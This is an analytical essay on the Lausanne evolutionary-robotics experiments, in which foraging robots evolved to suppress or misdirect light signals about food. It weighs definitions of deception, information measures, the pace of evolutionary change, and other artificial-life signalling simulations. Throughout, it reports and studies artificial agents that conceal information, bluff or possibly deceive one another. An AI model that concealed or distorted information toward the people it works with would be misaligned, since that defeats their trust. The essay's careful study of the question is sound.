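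The other 2.3%, which were strongly attracted or strongly repelled, averaged only 0.01. Mitri attributes the poorer performance of unrelated robots with working lights to this minority. That makes sense, since a network that overreacts to blue light does no harm when there is none. But the minority accounts for only part of the loss. If these robots had scored 0.29 like the best group, the population's average would have been about 2% higher, whereas the lights had lowered performance by 4.7%. Disadvantages among the other robots, too small to show up as significant, might account for the rest.

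In theory, a trait should vary more when selection on it is weak. Studies of animals had not confirmed this, possibly because biologists had to judge the strength of selection indirectly. In the robots, responses to blue light varied more within populations whose lights had dimmed than within those whose lights flashed at random, but only slightly (the average standard deviations were 0.15 and 0.13). Mitri and colleagues suggest that weak selection might also help explain why some moths' camouflage colours vary so much. Biologists would need to test that idea, and Mitri told Zyga that the group did not claim its robots were the same as any animal.

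A conflict of interest can also produce variety in another way. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* describes a selection experiment with bacteria that release signal molecules to coordinate shared activities. When relatedness was lower, populations evolved to signal less, and a gene involved in making the signal was less active. The researchers expected these populations to be a mixture of cooperators and cheats that exploit the signalling of others. Cheats can thrive in such a mixture as long as there are enough cooperators to exploit, so selection can help maintain both types. The robots' similar scores suggest weak selection instead, at least for their responses to light. Mitri did not publish the same comparison for robots that shone at the food and robots that stayed dark, so exploitation may still have helped keep their signals varied.

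## Did the robots deceive one another, or only withhold information?

The Lausanne researchers changed their answer. In 2007, Floreano and colleagues wrote that unrelated robots competing as individuals evolved "deceptive communication strategies". They used "deceptive" in the abstract, results and discussion without defining it. Two years later, Mitri and colleagues described robots in the same kind of population as concealing, hiding and suppressing information. The word "deception" appears in their article only in the titles of cited works.

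One chapter of Mitri's thesis reuses the text of the 2007 article, so the change can be seen in individual sentences. The article lists "deceptive signaling" among the things that simple robots can evolve, but Mitri replaces this with "communication that decreases performance of receivers". In the introduction to the thesis, Mitri writes that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other".

The wording changed more than the evidence between 2007 and 2009. Floreano and colleagues already knew in 2007 that robots approached randomly flashing lights, and suspected that the robots had first revealed the food by accident. The 2009 study measured how much the light revealed about the food and showed that it fell. Mitri presents the result as a reply to the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who argued in 1978 that deceivers should spread whenever they can outbreed honest animals. Mitri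 writes that deception is "not the only outcome to be expected" when interests conflict, because animals can also suppress the cues they give off.

### What counts as deception

A definition of deception has to classify three behaviors. The robots flashed their lights at random in the first generations, later kept them off at the food, and when they did turn them on, mostly did so away from it.

Definitions of human deception usually require an intent to make another person believe something false. By that standard no robot deceived another, since a network with 33 weights and no real memory is too simple to represent what other robots believe. But the same standard excludes some animals that biologists call deceptive. Female *Photuris* fireflies, for example, copy the flashes of females from another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond.

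Biologists define deception by benefit rather than intention, as Artiga and Paternotte (2017) explain in *Deception*. For William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, an animal deceives when it gives a false signal and another animal responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal were true. Many biologists also follow John Maynard Smith and David Harper, who count something as a signal only if both it and the response to it have evolved. The robots' random flashing does not qualify as a signal, because selection did not shape its timing. Keeping the light ring off is harder to classify, because a robot with its ring off is normally invisible to the others.

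Other definitions come from signalling games. In the basic version, which Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, takes from the philosopher David Lewis, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Artiga and Paternotte reconstruct Skyrms's definition of deception as three conditions: the signal carries misinformation, senders systematically gain from it, and receivers systematically lose. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* is

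log₂ (*P*(*q* | *m*) / *P*(*q*))

where *P*(*q*) is the probability of the state before the signal and *P*(*q* | *m*) the probability after it. A signal misinforms if it makes the true state less probable or a false one more probable.

Even a useful signal often misinforms in this sense. Suppose again that the food lies in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. When the food is in one of the dimmer quadrants, the light has lowered the probability of the right direction from 25% to 16%, a change of −0.64 bits. The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* proposes a similar test, based on whether a signal lowers the probability that the receiver assigns to the true state. The light would fail that test 48% of the time, although a robot that always followed it would double its chance of heading the right way. Random flashing can misinform too, but a robot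 that flashes at random beside the food does not benefit from attracting rivals.

Artiga and Paternotte define deception by its function. A behaviour is deceptive if it exists because it misinforms others or keeps them from learning something, and if it succeeds in doing so. They leave gains and losses out of the definition because a white lie can help the person deceived. The definition covers animals that find food but withhold their usual call. It also covers robots that stay dark at the food, a behaviour that spread because it kept rivals from finding the place.

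Artiga and Paternotte's later account, *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), is narrower. A deceptive trait must partly copy something else, as a stick insect copies a branch, and must cause the receiver to form the same representation that the original would, but falsely. Simply hiding does not qualify, and they leave open whether transparency does. A robot that stays dark is much like a transparent animal. A robot that shines its light on empty floor is a better candidate for deception, since the light looks like one at the food.

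Mitri compares receivers' scores among companions that control their lights with two baselines, which are their scores among companions that flash at random and their scores when they cannot see the lights. Signals are unreliable if receivers score below the first baseline, and may also be deceptive if they score below the second. If the baselines were 0.32 and 0.29, to use invented numbers, a score of 0.30 would indicate unreliable but not deceptive signals, while 0.27 would indicate signals that may be both. Mitri's glossary also requires that a deceptive signal evolved because of its negative effect on receivers. Mitri's examples of deception include great tits that give false alarm calls to clear a crowded feeding place. Artiga and Paternotte count camouflage as deception, but in Mitri's terms it is only unreliable.

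| Definition | Flashing at random | Staying dark at the food | Shining mostly away from the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to create a false belief | No | No | No |
| Searcy and Nowicki | No | Only if darkness is a signal | If it benefits the robot that shines |
| Skyrms | No | Only if darkness is a signal | If the robot that shines gains and the others lose |
| Artiga and Paternotte, 2017 | No | Yes | If it evolved because it misinforms |
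| Artiga and Paternotte, 2023 | No | Doubtful | If it evolved because it passes for light at the food |
| Mitri | No | No | If it evolved because it leaves others worse off than not seeing it |

Whether a robot deceives others by staying dark depends mostly on how deception is defined. Deciding whether it deceives them by lighting up away from the food requires knowing which robots gained and which lost.

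### The case for calling it deception

Working lights lowered the scores of unrelated, competing robots by 4.7%. Silence alone cannot explain this, because robots that always kept their lights off would do as well as the controls, whose lights did not work. The lower score suggests that the light they still emitted did harm. The 2010 experiments also suggest this, since unrelated robots that could not see blue outscored those that could. That comparison is close to the one in Mitri's definition of a deceptive signal, although Mitri rejects the word "deceptive" for these robots in the thesis.

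Robots in most of the 2007 populations were also still drawn to blue light at the end of the experiment, and other robots could exploit this attraction.

A robot can even send a rival the wrong way by staying dark. Suppose one robot is feeding to the west of a searching robot and another is wandering to the east. If both shine equally brightly, the searching robot sees as much blue light on one side as on the other. If the feeding robot goes dark, the only remaining light draws the searching robot east, away from the food, even though the feeding robot has emitted no false signal.

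### Did the lights evolve as lures?

The robots do not seem to have evolved to shine away from the food as a lure, meaning because the light drew rivals away. They started out shining about half the time everywhere, and they came to shine less both at the food and away from it. If luring had been an advantage, the light away from the food would probably have increased. Mitri nevertheless comes close to claiming that the robots evolved to lure rivals in the conclusion of the thesis, which describes selection to shine less at the food "and instead produce signals in other areas of the arena".

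This evidence is not conclusive, because some of the weights that control the lamp affect it everywhere in the arena. Selection for darkness near the food could also have dimmed the robots elsewhere and hidden a small advantage of luring.

However, a wandering robot probably gains little by drawing rivals towards itself. Doing so mainly helps the robots that are already feeding, and the wanderer benefits only if it later reaches the food and finds more room there. Lowering its nine companions' scores does little for its rank among 1,000 robots. A robot that keeps its light off at the food, by contrast, immediately protects its own place.

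Blue light was still a weak guide to the food after 500 generations because so many robots gathered there. On balance, the light did not point away from the food.

### Which robots lost points?

Having lights lowered the average score, which is puzzling if the light was still a weak guide to the food. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, but as calculated earlier, these robots can account for only about half of it.

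Even that half is poor evidence that other robots' lights misled them. The minority includes robots that fled from blue light as well as robots that rushed towards it. The cut-off points for an extreme response lie about equally far from the average response, 0.34 below it and 0.32 above, so both types probably contributed. Robots that flee from light cannot be doing badly because it lures them. They may do badly because they stay away from food that the light often does mark.

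Mutation is a simpler explanation. The eight weights connecting the four blue-light inputs to the two tracks take up 64 bits of the genome. Each bit has a 1% chance of mutating, so about 47% of new genomes have a change in at least one of these weights. The changes make no difference when nobody's light works, but when lights do work, some of the changes make robots overreact. Populations with working lights would therefore lose some points even if the signals were honest. In the cooperative populations, the benefits of signalling could outweigh this loss.

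It is also possible that extreme responses to light did not cause the low scores. Bad wiring might make a robot overreact to blue light and separately make it poor at finding food. Testing the same robots with all the lights off would show whether their scores recover.

Still, deception does not have to work on everyone. An email can be fraudulent even if most people ignore it. The robots' mild responses at the end could also result from deception in earlier generations, if robots that followed the light too eagerly left fewer descendants. The 4.7% figure comes from the last 50 generations, but attraction to blue light peaked around generation 36, so the figure is weak evidence of how much harm the lights did when robots followed them most.

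### What the information index cannot show

The information index, *I*, does not distinguish truthful light from misleading light. Suppose the food lies in the dimmest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. *I* is then 0.12, the same as if the food lay in the brightest quadrant 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time. But with the food usually in the dimmest quadrant, a robot that heads for the brightest one goes the right way only 16% of the time, worse than the 25% expected by chance. Like *R*, *I* would be 1 if the light always pointed directly away from the food.

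Skyrms describes the same limitation in signalling games, where signals can carry as much information as possible while the receiver chooses the wrong action every time. A receiver that reversed its response could use that information. Some of the clone populations did something similar when they lit up at the poison and evolved to avoid blue light.

For this reason, consistently misleading signals tend to stop working, since they deceive only while receivers respond as if they were true. The philosopher Gregory McWhirter, whose proposal Artiga and Paternotte discuss, builds a similar idea into his definition of deception. A sender deceives only if it uses a message differently from the rest of its population. If darkness counts as a message, a robot that stayed dark at the food in an early generation might qualify, because most others still shone there. By generation 500, 61.5% of robots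 never shone at the food, so staying dark was normal and could no longer have counted as deception.

The value of *I* fell and stayed low. If the robots' light had changed from a good guide into a strongly misleading one, *I* should have fallen towards zero and then risen again, so this is evidence against strong misdirection. But *I* would be low whether the light pointed slightly towards the food or slightly away from it. The evidence that it pointed towards the food comes from where the robots gathered and their continued slight attraction to blue.

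### Lying robots in the press

Press accounts mixed the two descriptions. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, wrote that the robots evolved to "conceal that information and deceive one another". Most of the article describes concealment, with robots becoming "more secretive" and shining less near the food. The phrase "flat-out lies" appears only at the end, where Yong lists it with stealth, camouflage and jamming as ways animals might suppress or alter information.

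Yong also reported that a third of the robots were strongly drawn to blue light. These were the 36.1% whose attraction was more than twice the average. The average was 0.05 on a scale that goes up to 1, so an attraction just over 0.1 was enough to put a robot in this group.

Calling the robots liars is a stronger claim than calling them deceptive, because a lie is normally a statement. A robot could lie with its light only if the light meant something that could be false. Clone populations came closest to giving light such a meaning, because their robots emitted light at the food and tended to approach light. A robot that broke this convention might reasonably count as a liar. The unrelated competitors never established such a convention, and their light carried little information.

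### Experiments that would decide

In the simulator, one could test separately whether the light harmed the robots that saw it and whether it helped the robots that emitted it. The tests would use groups from several stages of evolution, such as generations 20, 50 and 500.

1. Run the same trials with one robot's blue-light inputs working and then with them set to zero. If the robot scores higher when it cannot see blue, its companions' light is harming it. The blind populations in the 2010 study are not an exact substitute, because they evolved separately and may have driven and shone differently.
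2. Let the robot see blue again, but make its companions flash at random. If it scores higher than it did with their evolved lights, its companions have made their light less useful. Together with the first test, this would distinguish light that is merely unreliable from light that does harm.
3. Switch off one robot's light whenever it is away from the food, and compare its score with its score in normal trials. If it does better with its light on, repeat the test with companions that cannot see blue. An advantage that then disappears must come from the way other robots respond.
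4. Record how often the food lies in the brightest quadrant, since *I* alone does not reveal whether the light points towards the food or away from it.

The third test matters most in deciding whether the word "deception" applies. A robot's light works as a lure if shining it away from the food helps the robot by drawing rivals off. Without that benefit, "information suppression" is the better description, even though a robot that follows the remaining light will sometimes go the wrong way.

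## Was the change gradual or sudden?

Whether the change was gradual or sudden depends on whether one looks at the average across populations, a single population, or a single robot. Averaged over 20 populations, the information that the robots' lights gave away fell smoothly for about 30 generations. Individual populations may have changed less smoothly, and a tiny change in one weight can switch a single robot from shining at the food to staying dark there.

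### The order of events

Mitri and colleagues dated the main changes in the populations that controlled their own lights.

| Generation | Average of the 20 populations |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Lights are on about half the time in every part of the arena |
| 16 | The information index, *I*, peaks at 0.12 |
| 22 | From here on, *I* is significantly lower than in populations with random lights |
| 36 | Attraction to blue light peaks |
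| 46 | The steep fall in *I* ends |
| 52 | From here on, robots shine less at the food than at the poison or on open floor |
| 200 | The decline in attraction ends |

The differences dated to generations 22 and 52 probably began earlier, because a difference becomes statistically significant only when it is large and consistent enough across the 20 populations. This may explain why *I* had finished its steep fall before the robots were reliably darker at the food than elsewhere. The robots were also dimming everywhere, so searching robots more often saw no blue light, and *I* includes those moments.

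*I* fell very consistently between generations 16 and 46. Its rank correlation with time was −0.997, where −1 would mean that it fell in every generation. Over 31 generations, about seven pairs of neighbouring generations in the wrong order would give a value of −0.997. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of each drop, so it would be the same if most of the fall had happened within two or three generations.

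Whether the change looks gradual or sudden also depends on the time scale of the chart. The steep fall took up 6% of the experiment, so it looks sudden on a chart of all 500 generations but would look gradual on a chart of the first 50.

### Why attraction kept rising

For 20 generations after *I* peaked, robots became more attracted to a light that was becoming less informative. Different weights control how each robot emits light and how it responds to light, so the two behaviours can evolve at different speeds.

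Attraction to the light rises as long as robots that are more attracted than average leave more descendants. This depends on how useful the light still is, so attraction can keep rising even while the light is becoming less useful.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best level of attraction to the light is 0.20 at generation 16, when the robots' average is only 0.08. By generation 30 the light has become a poorer guide and the best level has dropped to 0.14, but the average has reached 0.12, so selection still favours more attraction. The average peaks when it meets the falling best level, then declines with it.

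Attraction may also have started later because it is harder to evolve. One weight is enough to switch off a robot's light at the food, whereas steering towards blue light depends on eight weights.

The decline in attraction took about 164 generations, over five times as long as the steep fall in *I*. Mild attraction made little difference to a robot's score, so selection had little effect on it. If the lights ever seriously harmed the robots that followed them, they probably did so around generation 36, when attraction was strongest and most of the information had already gone.

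### One robot

A robot's light is on when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and off otherwise. In the invented example from the first section, the other inputs add up to 0.60 when the robot is on the food, so the light goes off there once the food sensor's weight drops below −0.60. The 256 possible weights are less than 0.01 apart, so a change of less than 0.01 can switch the light off, while a change from −0.65 to −0.90 makes no visible difference if the other inputs stay the same.

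A robot whose weighted inputs add up to a value close to the threshold can shine at the food on some occasions and not on others, as at least 27.3% of robots did at the end of the experiment. For example, if the food sensor's weight is −0.65, the sum is −0.05 and the light is off. If a neighbour then raises the blue input on the left from 0.2 to 0.5, the sum rises by 0.15, to 0.10, and the light comes on.

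Steering has no such threshold because the network's output directly sets the speed of each track, so a slightly different weight produces a slightly different turn. A small mutation can therefore switch off a robot's light abruptly, but it usually changes the robot's attraction to blue light only a little.

### One population

When a mutation makes one robot in a population of 1,000 stop emitting light at the food, the average share of time with the light on falls by at most 0.001. Each selected robot has five descendants on average, so even if every robot with the mutation reproduced, the mutation would need about five generations to spread through the population. Luck in the trials would slow its spread.

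Selection could begin before such a mutant appeared. The random weights in the first generation were as likely to be negative as positive, so at any moment about half the robots would have been dark if placed on the food. Some of these were dark everywhere and others only there. Once shining at the food became a disadvantage, selection could increase the proportion of robots already dark there, and later mutations could add to the effect. A population can therefore dim steadily even if each robot's light is either on or off.

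The population's light could also have dimmed in steps, for example if one lineage foraged well, kept its light dark, and quickly replaced the others. The published averages do not show which happened.

### The average of many populations

The curves that Mitri and colleagues published are averages of 20 populations, and each population's value is itself an average of 1,000 robots. This averaging can hide sudden changes in individual populations. Suppose that five populations each drop from shining 50% of the time at the food to 10% in a single generation, one each at generations 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40.

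| Generation | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 22 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 32 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.1 |
| 37 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 42 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The mean falls in five small steps, although no population ever shone 34% or 26% of the time. With 20 populations, each step would be only 2 percentage points, and the curve would look smooth.

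Psychologists have long known that group averages can hide how individuals learn. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's warning that infinitely many kinds of individual learning curve could produce the same average. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average performance improves gradually.

The median in the table has the opposite problem. It jumps from 0.5 to 0.1 between generations 27 and 32, although only one population changed in that time. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar effect in neural networks of different sizes, each trained several times from different random starting points. On some tasks the runs divided into successes and failures. The share of successes rose gradually with network size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once most runs succeeded.

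Infrequent measurements can also make a gradual change look sudden. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* (Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues, 2016) followed individual runs of a simulation in which robots had to find mates and could send each other a number. In one run, reproduction first jumped at about the 50th snapshot, when the robots began to send signals that revealed their latitude. By the 600th snapshot, reproduction had reached a new plateau, and the robots were using a kind of dialogue in which a signal's meaning depended on the other robot's reply.

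Grouchy and colleagues think a series of mutations and recombinations probably produced the dialogue, since a single birth was unlikely to combine all the changes. Their snapshots were 100,000 time steps apart, and documenting each change would require snapshots several orders of magnitude more frequent.

### What individual runs would add

The steep fall in average information was over by generation 46, so if populations changed in jumps, most of the important jumps must have come within the same few dozen generations. Curves for individual populations would show whether there were any jumps. The data for these curves existed at the time, because Mitri calculated the strength of selection separately for every population in every generation.

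*A multi-agent evolutionary robotics framework to train spiking neural networks* (2020) describes a single run in which simulated robots evolved to catch food. They moved at random at first, and after about 100 generations they began to use what they saw. Around generation 1,400 they started to hunt, covering more ground and turning to scan for food, and their efficiency improved rapidly. Averaging many runs would have made this improvement look more gradual if the populations had started hunting at different times.

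Researchers can keep the advantages of averaging by lining up the runs differently. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, recommend this for experiments on animal learning. Researchers find the point at which each animal reaches a set level of performance, then average the curves around that point rather than from the first day of training. For the robots, that point could be the first generation in which a population's lights are on for less than 25% of the time at the food.

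Noise can create a false jump in such an average, because a population may first drop below 25% partly by luck. It would be safer to use half of the trials to find the generation of the first drop and the other half to draw the curve.

The distribution of brightness within each population would also help distinguish the two explanations. If a dark lineage took over, the population should contain distinct bright and dark groups for a while, with the dark group growing. If the robots dimmed together, a single group should move gradually from bright to dark.

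Recording the weighted sum that controls the light would be even more informative, since this sum can move towards zero for many generations before the light seems to go out suddenly. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe a similar advantage in mice that had to lick in response to one tone but not another. The mice began to hesitate before wrong licks much earlier than a count of licks would have suggested.

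### Why the robots could go dark without getting worse first

Evolution is often slow to cross a fitness valley, where the intermediate forms do worse than both the old form and the new one. Robots that competed with unrelated companions faced no obvious valley in evolving to stop lighting up at the food. A robot that lit up there 40% of the time instead of 50% attracted slightly fewer rivals, and one that lit up 30% of the time attracted fewer still. Each reduction helped the robot whether or not the others changed their behaviour.

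Whether there is a fitness valley depends on how a robot scores relative to its rivals, so the harm that working lights did to the population as a whole is irrelevant.

The timing suggests that going dark did not require crossing a fitness valley. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) analyses a mathematical model in which the intermediate forms are at a disadvantage in every phase of the environment. Crossings in the model are very rare but fast. If going dark had required such a crossing, some of the 20 populations would probably have waited much longer than others, and the average would have taken far more than 30 generations to fall.

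### Why conventions were harder to change

Switching between lighting up at the food and lighting up at the poison is harder, because robots must change both their signal and their response. The table shows the possible combinations for clones under group-level selection, with the average scores that Floreano and colleagues reported for the two established conventions.

| | Robots approach blue light | Robots avoid blue light |
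|---|---|---|
| Lights on at the food | 259.6 points | Lights drive robots away from the food |
| Lights on at the poison | Lights attract robots to the poison | 197.0 points |

A population that starts with the poison convention would gain more than 60 points by switching. But if only its signals or only its responses change, its lights send robots the wrong way, and the whole group does worse because all ten robots in a group of clones share any mutation.

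Both changes are unlikely to occur in the same genome at once. If each appeared in one new genome out of 1,000 (an invented rate), both would appear together in one out of a million. A population of clones produces only 100 new genomes per generation, so this would take 10,000 generations on average. The last 200 generations of the eight populations with the poison convention total only 1,600.

Floreano and colleagues saw no switches in this treatment during those 200 generations. They saw four in the other two cooperative treatments, where robots signalled much less at the poison. Three were in populations of clones under individual-level selection and one in a population of unrelated robots under group-level selection. All four populations switched from signalling at the poison to signalling at the food.

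A weak signal is probably easier to replace. If robots have their lights on for only 18% of their time at the poison, other robots gain little by avoiding blue light. A mutation that disrupts the signalling then does less damage, so the fitness valley is shallow enough for the population to cross.

The treatments also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not prove that weak signals made the switches possible. For instance, unrelated robots had 1,000 different genomes in each generation instead of 100, so selection could act on more combinations. This difference cannot explain the three switches among clones, which had 100 genomes in both treatments.

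Floreano and colleagues inferred the valley from the lack of switches between conventions and from how the two conventions work. A direct test is possible because each of the network's three outputs has its own weights. One could combine the light weights from a population with the food convention and the track weights from a population with the poison convention. The resulting robots should do worse than either parent population, and should improve when their lights are switched off. Combining weights from two populations with the same convention would show how much of the loss comes from mixing weights that did not evolve together.

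### When chance decides the signal

Wischmann and colleagues studied how populations develop different signaling systems and become locked into them. They evolved 20 populations of robots under identical conditions for 1,000 generations. The robots lived in groups of 20 clones, so they had no reason to hide food from one another, and the experiment is not about deception.

The arena had a single food source and no poison, and the robots could emit blue or green light, but not both at once.

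All 20 populations evolved to use one colour at the food, which the researchers called the primary colour. On average, robots emitted it for 86% of their time there and only 5.9% of their time elsewhere. The populations differed mainly in how they used the other colour. In 11, robots hardly used it. In the other nine, they often emitted it away from the food, so it indicated that no food was nearby.

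The populations with one signal scored higher on average, at 0.196 compared with 0.168. (The article gives the difference as 15.3%, though these averages differ by nearly 17%.) Even so, the populations with two signals kept both. Wischmann and colleagues suggest that a fitness valley separated the two systems, as in the 2007 study.

Populations that ended up with one signal diverged from the others within the first ten generations. In the one-signal populations, the primary colour at the food soon became more common than the second colour elsewhere, which had almost disappeared by generation 50. In the others, the second colour spread faster and remained at least as common as the primary colour at the food.

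To find out which signals the robots relied on, the researchers blocked each colour, either at the food or elsewhere, in every generation of every population.

| Blocked light | Populations with one signal | Populations with two signals |
|---|---|---|
| Primary colour at the food | Scores fell from generation 20 onwards | Scores fell |
| Primary colour elsewhere | No significant effect | No significant effect |
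| Second colour at the food | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Second colour elsewhere | No significant effect | Scores fell in every generation after the first |

In the populations that kept the second colour, it was already useful in generation 2, so a mutation that removed it put robots at a disadvantage. In the other populations it never had a measurable benefit, so robots could lose it without doing worse. Small random differences at the start thus changed which later mutations were advantageous. Biologists call this dependence on earlier chance events historical contingency.

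The blocking tests are stronger evidence than the correlations in the same study because blocking the light tests whether it affects performance. In the populations with two signals, for example, use of the second colour away from the food correlated with performance over the 1,000 generations (0.84). But both rose as the robots evolved, and could have done so even if neither affected the other.

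These results are also averages over the 11 populations of one type and the nine of the other. The researchers sorted the populations by how they signalled at the end and then looked back at their histories, so the averages were bound to diverge at some point, though not necessarily so early. An individual population could have settled on its system somewhat before or after generation 10.

### How the less efficient system won

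At the end of the experiment, Wischmann and colleagues put ten robots from one population and ten from another in the same arena. They tested every pair of populations this way, using many different groups from each.

| | Score within own population | Score in competition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.196 | 0.111 | −43.6% |
| Two signals | 0.168 | 0.140 | −16.1% |

The populations with two signals now did better, although no robot had ever evolved in competition with another population.

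One possible reason is that the colours had different meanings in different populations. If robots from one population emit green at the food and robots from another emit green away from it, the first may follow the second to places without food. Populations with two signals would cause this confusion more often because their robots also emit light while searching. The researchers could check this by comparing pairs of populations that use the colours differently with pairs that use them the same way.

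Even if this explanation is right, the lights did not evolve to mislead. The robots would be using a signal outside the population in which it evolved, where it could be misunderstood.

Chance therefore strongly affected which signals cooperative robots evolved, and those signals could last for hundreds of generations. Competition between unrelated robots had a more predictable outcome. In the 2007 study, robots in all 20 populations of unrelated competitors tended to emit light far from the food.

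### Could the robots start sharing again?

Silence might also be hard to reverse, because signals and responses are useless without each other. Montes-Gonzalez notes that populations that do not communicate tend to stay that way.

The competing Lausanne robots may be an exception, since they never became completely silent or completely indifferent to light.

One could test whether a history of competition slows the evolution of reliable signals by forming groups of clones from the generation 500 robots and continuing the experiment. Clone groups with new random genomes would evolve under the same conditions for comparison. The formerly competing robots might well develop reliable signals faster, since they can already find food and have no strong convention to give up.

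## Do other artificial-life systems show the same pattern?

Only some other artificial-life systems show the same pattern. Artificial life is the study of lifelike processes, such as evolution, in computer programs and machines. Researchers have simulated many populations whose members could gain by withholding or distorting information. Some evolved silence, while others evolved meaningless signals, bluffing or stable honesty.

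Much of the difference depends on whether a signaller gains or loses when others respond. A robot at the Lausanne food source may lose its place if others follow its light, so it does best to hide. An animal threatening a rival does best to exaggerate because it gains if the rival retreats.

### Silence and noise

*Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication* (Noble, 1999) reduced the problem to a game between a signaller and a receiver. For example, food is present half the time, and only the signaller knows when. The signaller can send a signal at a cost of *C*S or stay silent, and the receiver can respond at a cost of *C*R or do nothing. If the receiver responds when food is present, the signaller gets a payoff of *P*S and the receiver gets *P*R, either of which can be negative. If there is no food, the only effect of a response is that the receiver loses *C*R.

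Honest signalling is stable if

*P*S > *C*S > 0 and *P*R > *C*R > 0

so both must gain more from the response than they pay for their part in it. An animal that calls others to a limited food source has to share it, which makes *P*S negative. However cheap the call is, the animal does better to keep quiet.

Noble also let populations of 100 evolve for 500 generations, using 121 combinations of *P*S and *P*R. Each combination ran 25 times from an honest population and 25 times from one that had never signalled, for about 6,000 runs in total. Lasting communication evolved only at combinations where both sides benefited. In a second version, where signals could vary continuously in cost, communication also came and went at combinations near the edge of that range.

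The competing Lausanne robots broadly fit this prediction, but they never became as uninformative as Noble's silent signallers. Noble's receivers had no source of information except the signal, whereas the robots physically gathered at the food, and even a crowd of dim robots there gave off some light.

Silence can also evolve when signallers have no reason to hide information. A receiver that always responds gains *P*R half the time and loses *C*R every time, so it benefits overall if *P*R is more than twice *C*R. Signallers then gain nothing by signalling, because they get the response anyway. Some of Noble's populations stayed in this state even though honest signalling would have given them higher scores. A lack of signals is therefore poor evidence of suppression unless one also knows how signalling would have affected the signaller. In the Lausanne experiments, the comparison with random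 lights helped to show this effect.

When signaling does not reduce fitness and no other individual responds to the signals, selection does not act against them, and they can persist as noise. The Lausanne robots that could not see blue kept flashing for this reason, although their flashes still happened to mark the food.

Noble found two conditions under which signals evolved that helped the signaller at the receiver's expense. In one, receivers earned a bonus for responding easily, as they might if they used the same sense to find food. In the other, the receivers' response thresholds mutated less often and in smaller steps than the signals did.

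The Lausanne robots partly met the first condition, since the crowd at the food gave them a reason to keep following blue light. But exploitation also requires the signaller to gain when others follow, and these robots probably gained little or nothing.

### When bluffing pays

Threats are different because the signaller benefits when others respond. De Bourcier and Wheeler (1995), in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, simulated animals that searched for food on a flat plane and could threaten one another. An animal died when its energy ran out and produced one offspring when it had stored enough, so the simulation used no scoring rule.

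Each animal had a level of aggression, which determined how likely it was to move straight at others. If two animals touched, they fought, and each lost 100 units of energy per time step. An animal signalled whenever another was in view, and the stronger the signal, the more likely the other was to retreat. The strength of the signal was

*S* = *A* × (1 + *C*/100)

where *A* is the animal's actual aggression and *C* is an inherited percentage of exaggeration between 0 and 100.

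The researchers varied how much energy signalling used. At the low setting, an animal with the starting aggression of 100 used 0.2 units of energy per time step for an honest signal and 0.4 for one that doubled its apparent aggression. At the high setting, it used 20 and 40. One particle of food supplied 45 units, so the exaggerated signal then used almost a whole particle's energy at every step.

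When signalling carried a small penalty, the most extreme bluffers, which exaggerated by 75% to 100%, were by far the most successful in every run. Animals that exaggerated by less than 50% always dominated when the penalty was large. Bluffing never disappeared, however, and when the researchers raised the penalty much further to try to make signals more honest, the whole population died out.

In a second experiment, the animals could also evolve how seriously they took threats. When threats were easy to make, the animals that took them most seriously usually did best, even though opponents could bluff. According to De Bourcier and Wheeler, this was because threats were the only information an animal had about its opponent, and animals that ignored them got into more fights. A bluff can therefore keep working for a long time if checking it is dangerous.

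When signalling carried a large penalty, most animals signalled less than half of their actual aggression, and most receivers gave the signals extra weight. If a signaller shows 50% of its aggression and the receiver doubles what it sees, the signal is literally false but doesn't mislead the receiver, which reacts exactly as it would to an honest signal. The signaller incurs only half the penalty.

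The evidence for these patterns is less systematic than Noble's. De Bourcier and Wheeler ran the simulation many times but illustrated the results with single typical runs, and they said their analysis of the second experiment was at an early stage.

Communication in Noble's game also almost disappeared when signallers benefited from a response whether or not there was food, because the signal no longer reliably indicated food. It largely recovered when signalling in the absence of food carried five times the normal penalty. This is the handicap principle again, since false signallers faced a higher penalty.

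### Punishing deceivers

Punishment is another way to discourage false signals. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) describes a simulation inspired by paper wasps, whose facial markings indicate their aggressiveness. Its 3,000 agents belonged to three castes with low, medium or high aggression. Weak agents could bluff by signalling that they were stronger, and strong ones could pretend to be weak to draw others into losing fights. At the start, 85% of the agents signalled deceptively.

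A fight revealed an agent's true strength, and the winner took more of the loser's resources if the loser had signalled falsely. For example, a low-aggression agent started with 50 points and kept 12.5 if it signalled honestly and lost to a high-aggression agent. If it had bluffed, it lost everything, and a new agent replaced it. Punishment benefited the punisher, so agents didn't need to be altruistic to punish, and even those that deceived others punished agents that tried to deceive them.

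Deception died out under severe punishment but persisted under somewhat milder punishment, at rates that differed between castes. The way the model replaces agents may partly explain why deception disappeared completely. A new agent copies the signalling strategy of the richer of two randomly chosen members of its caste, so a strategy becomes less likely to be copied as it gets rarer. In the Lausanne experiments, by contrast, mutation kept reintroducing behaviour that selection had removed.

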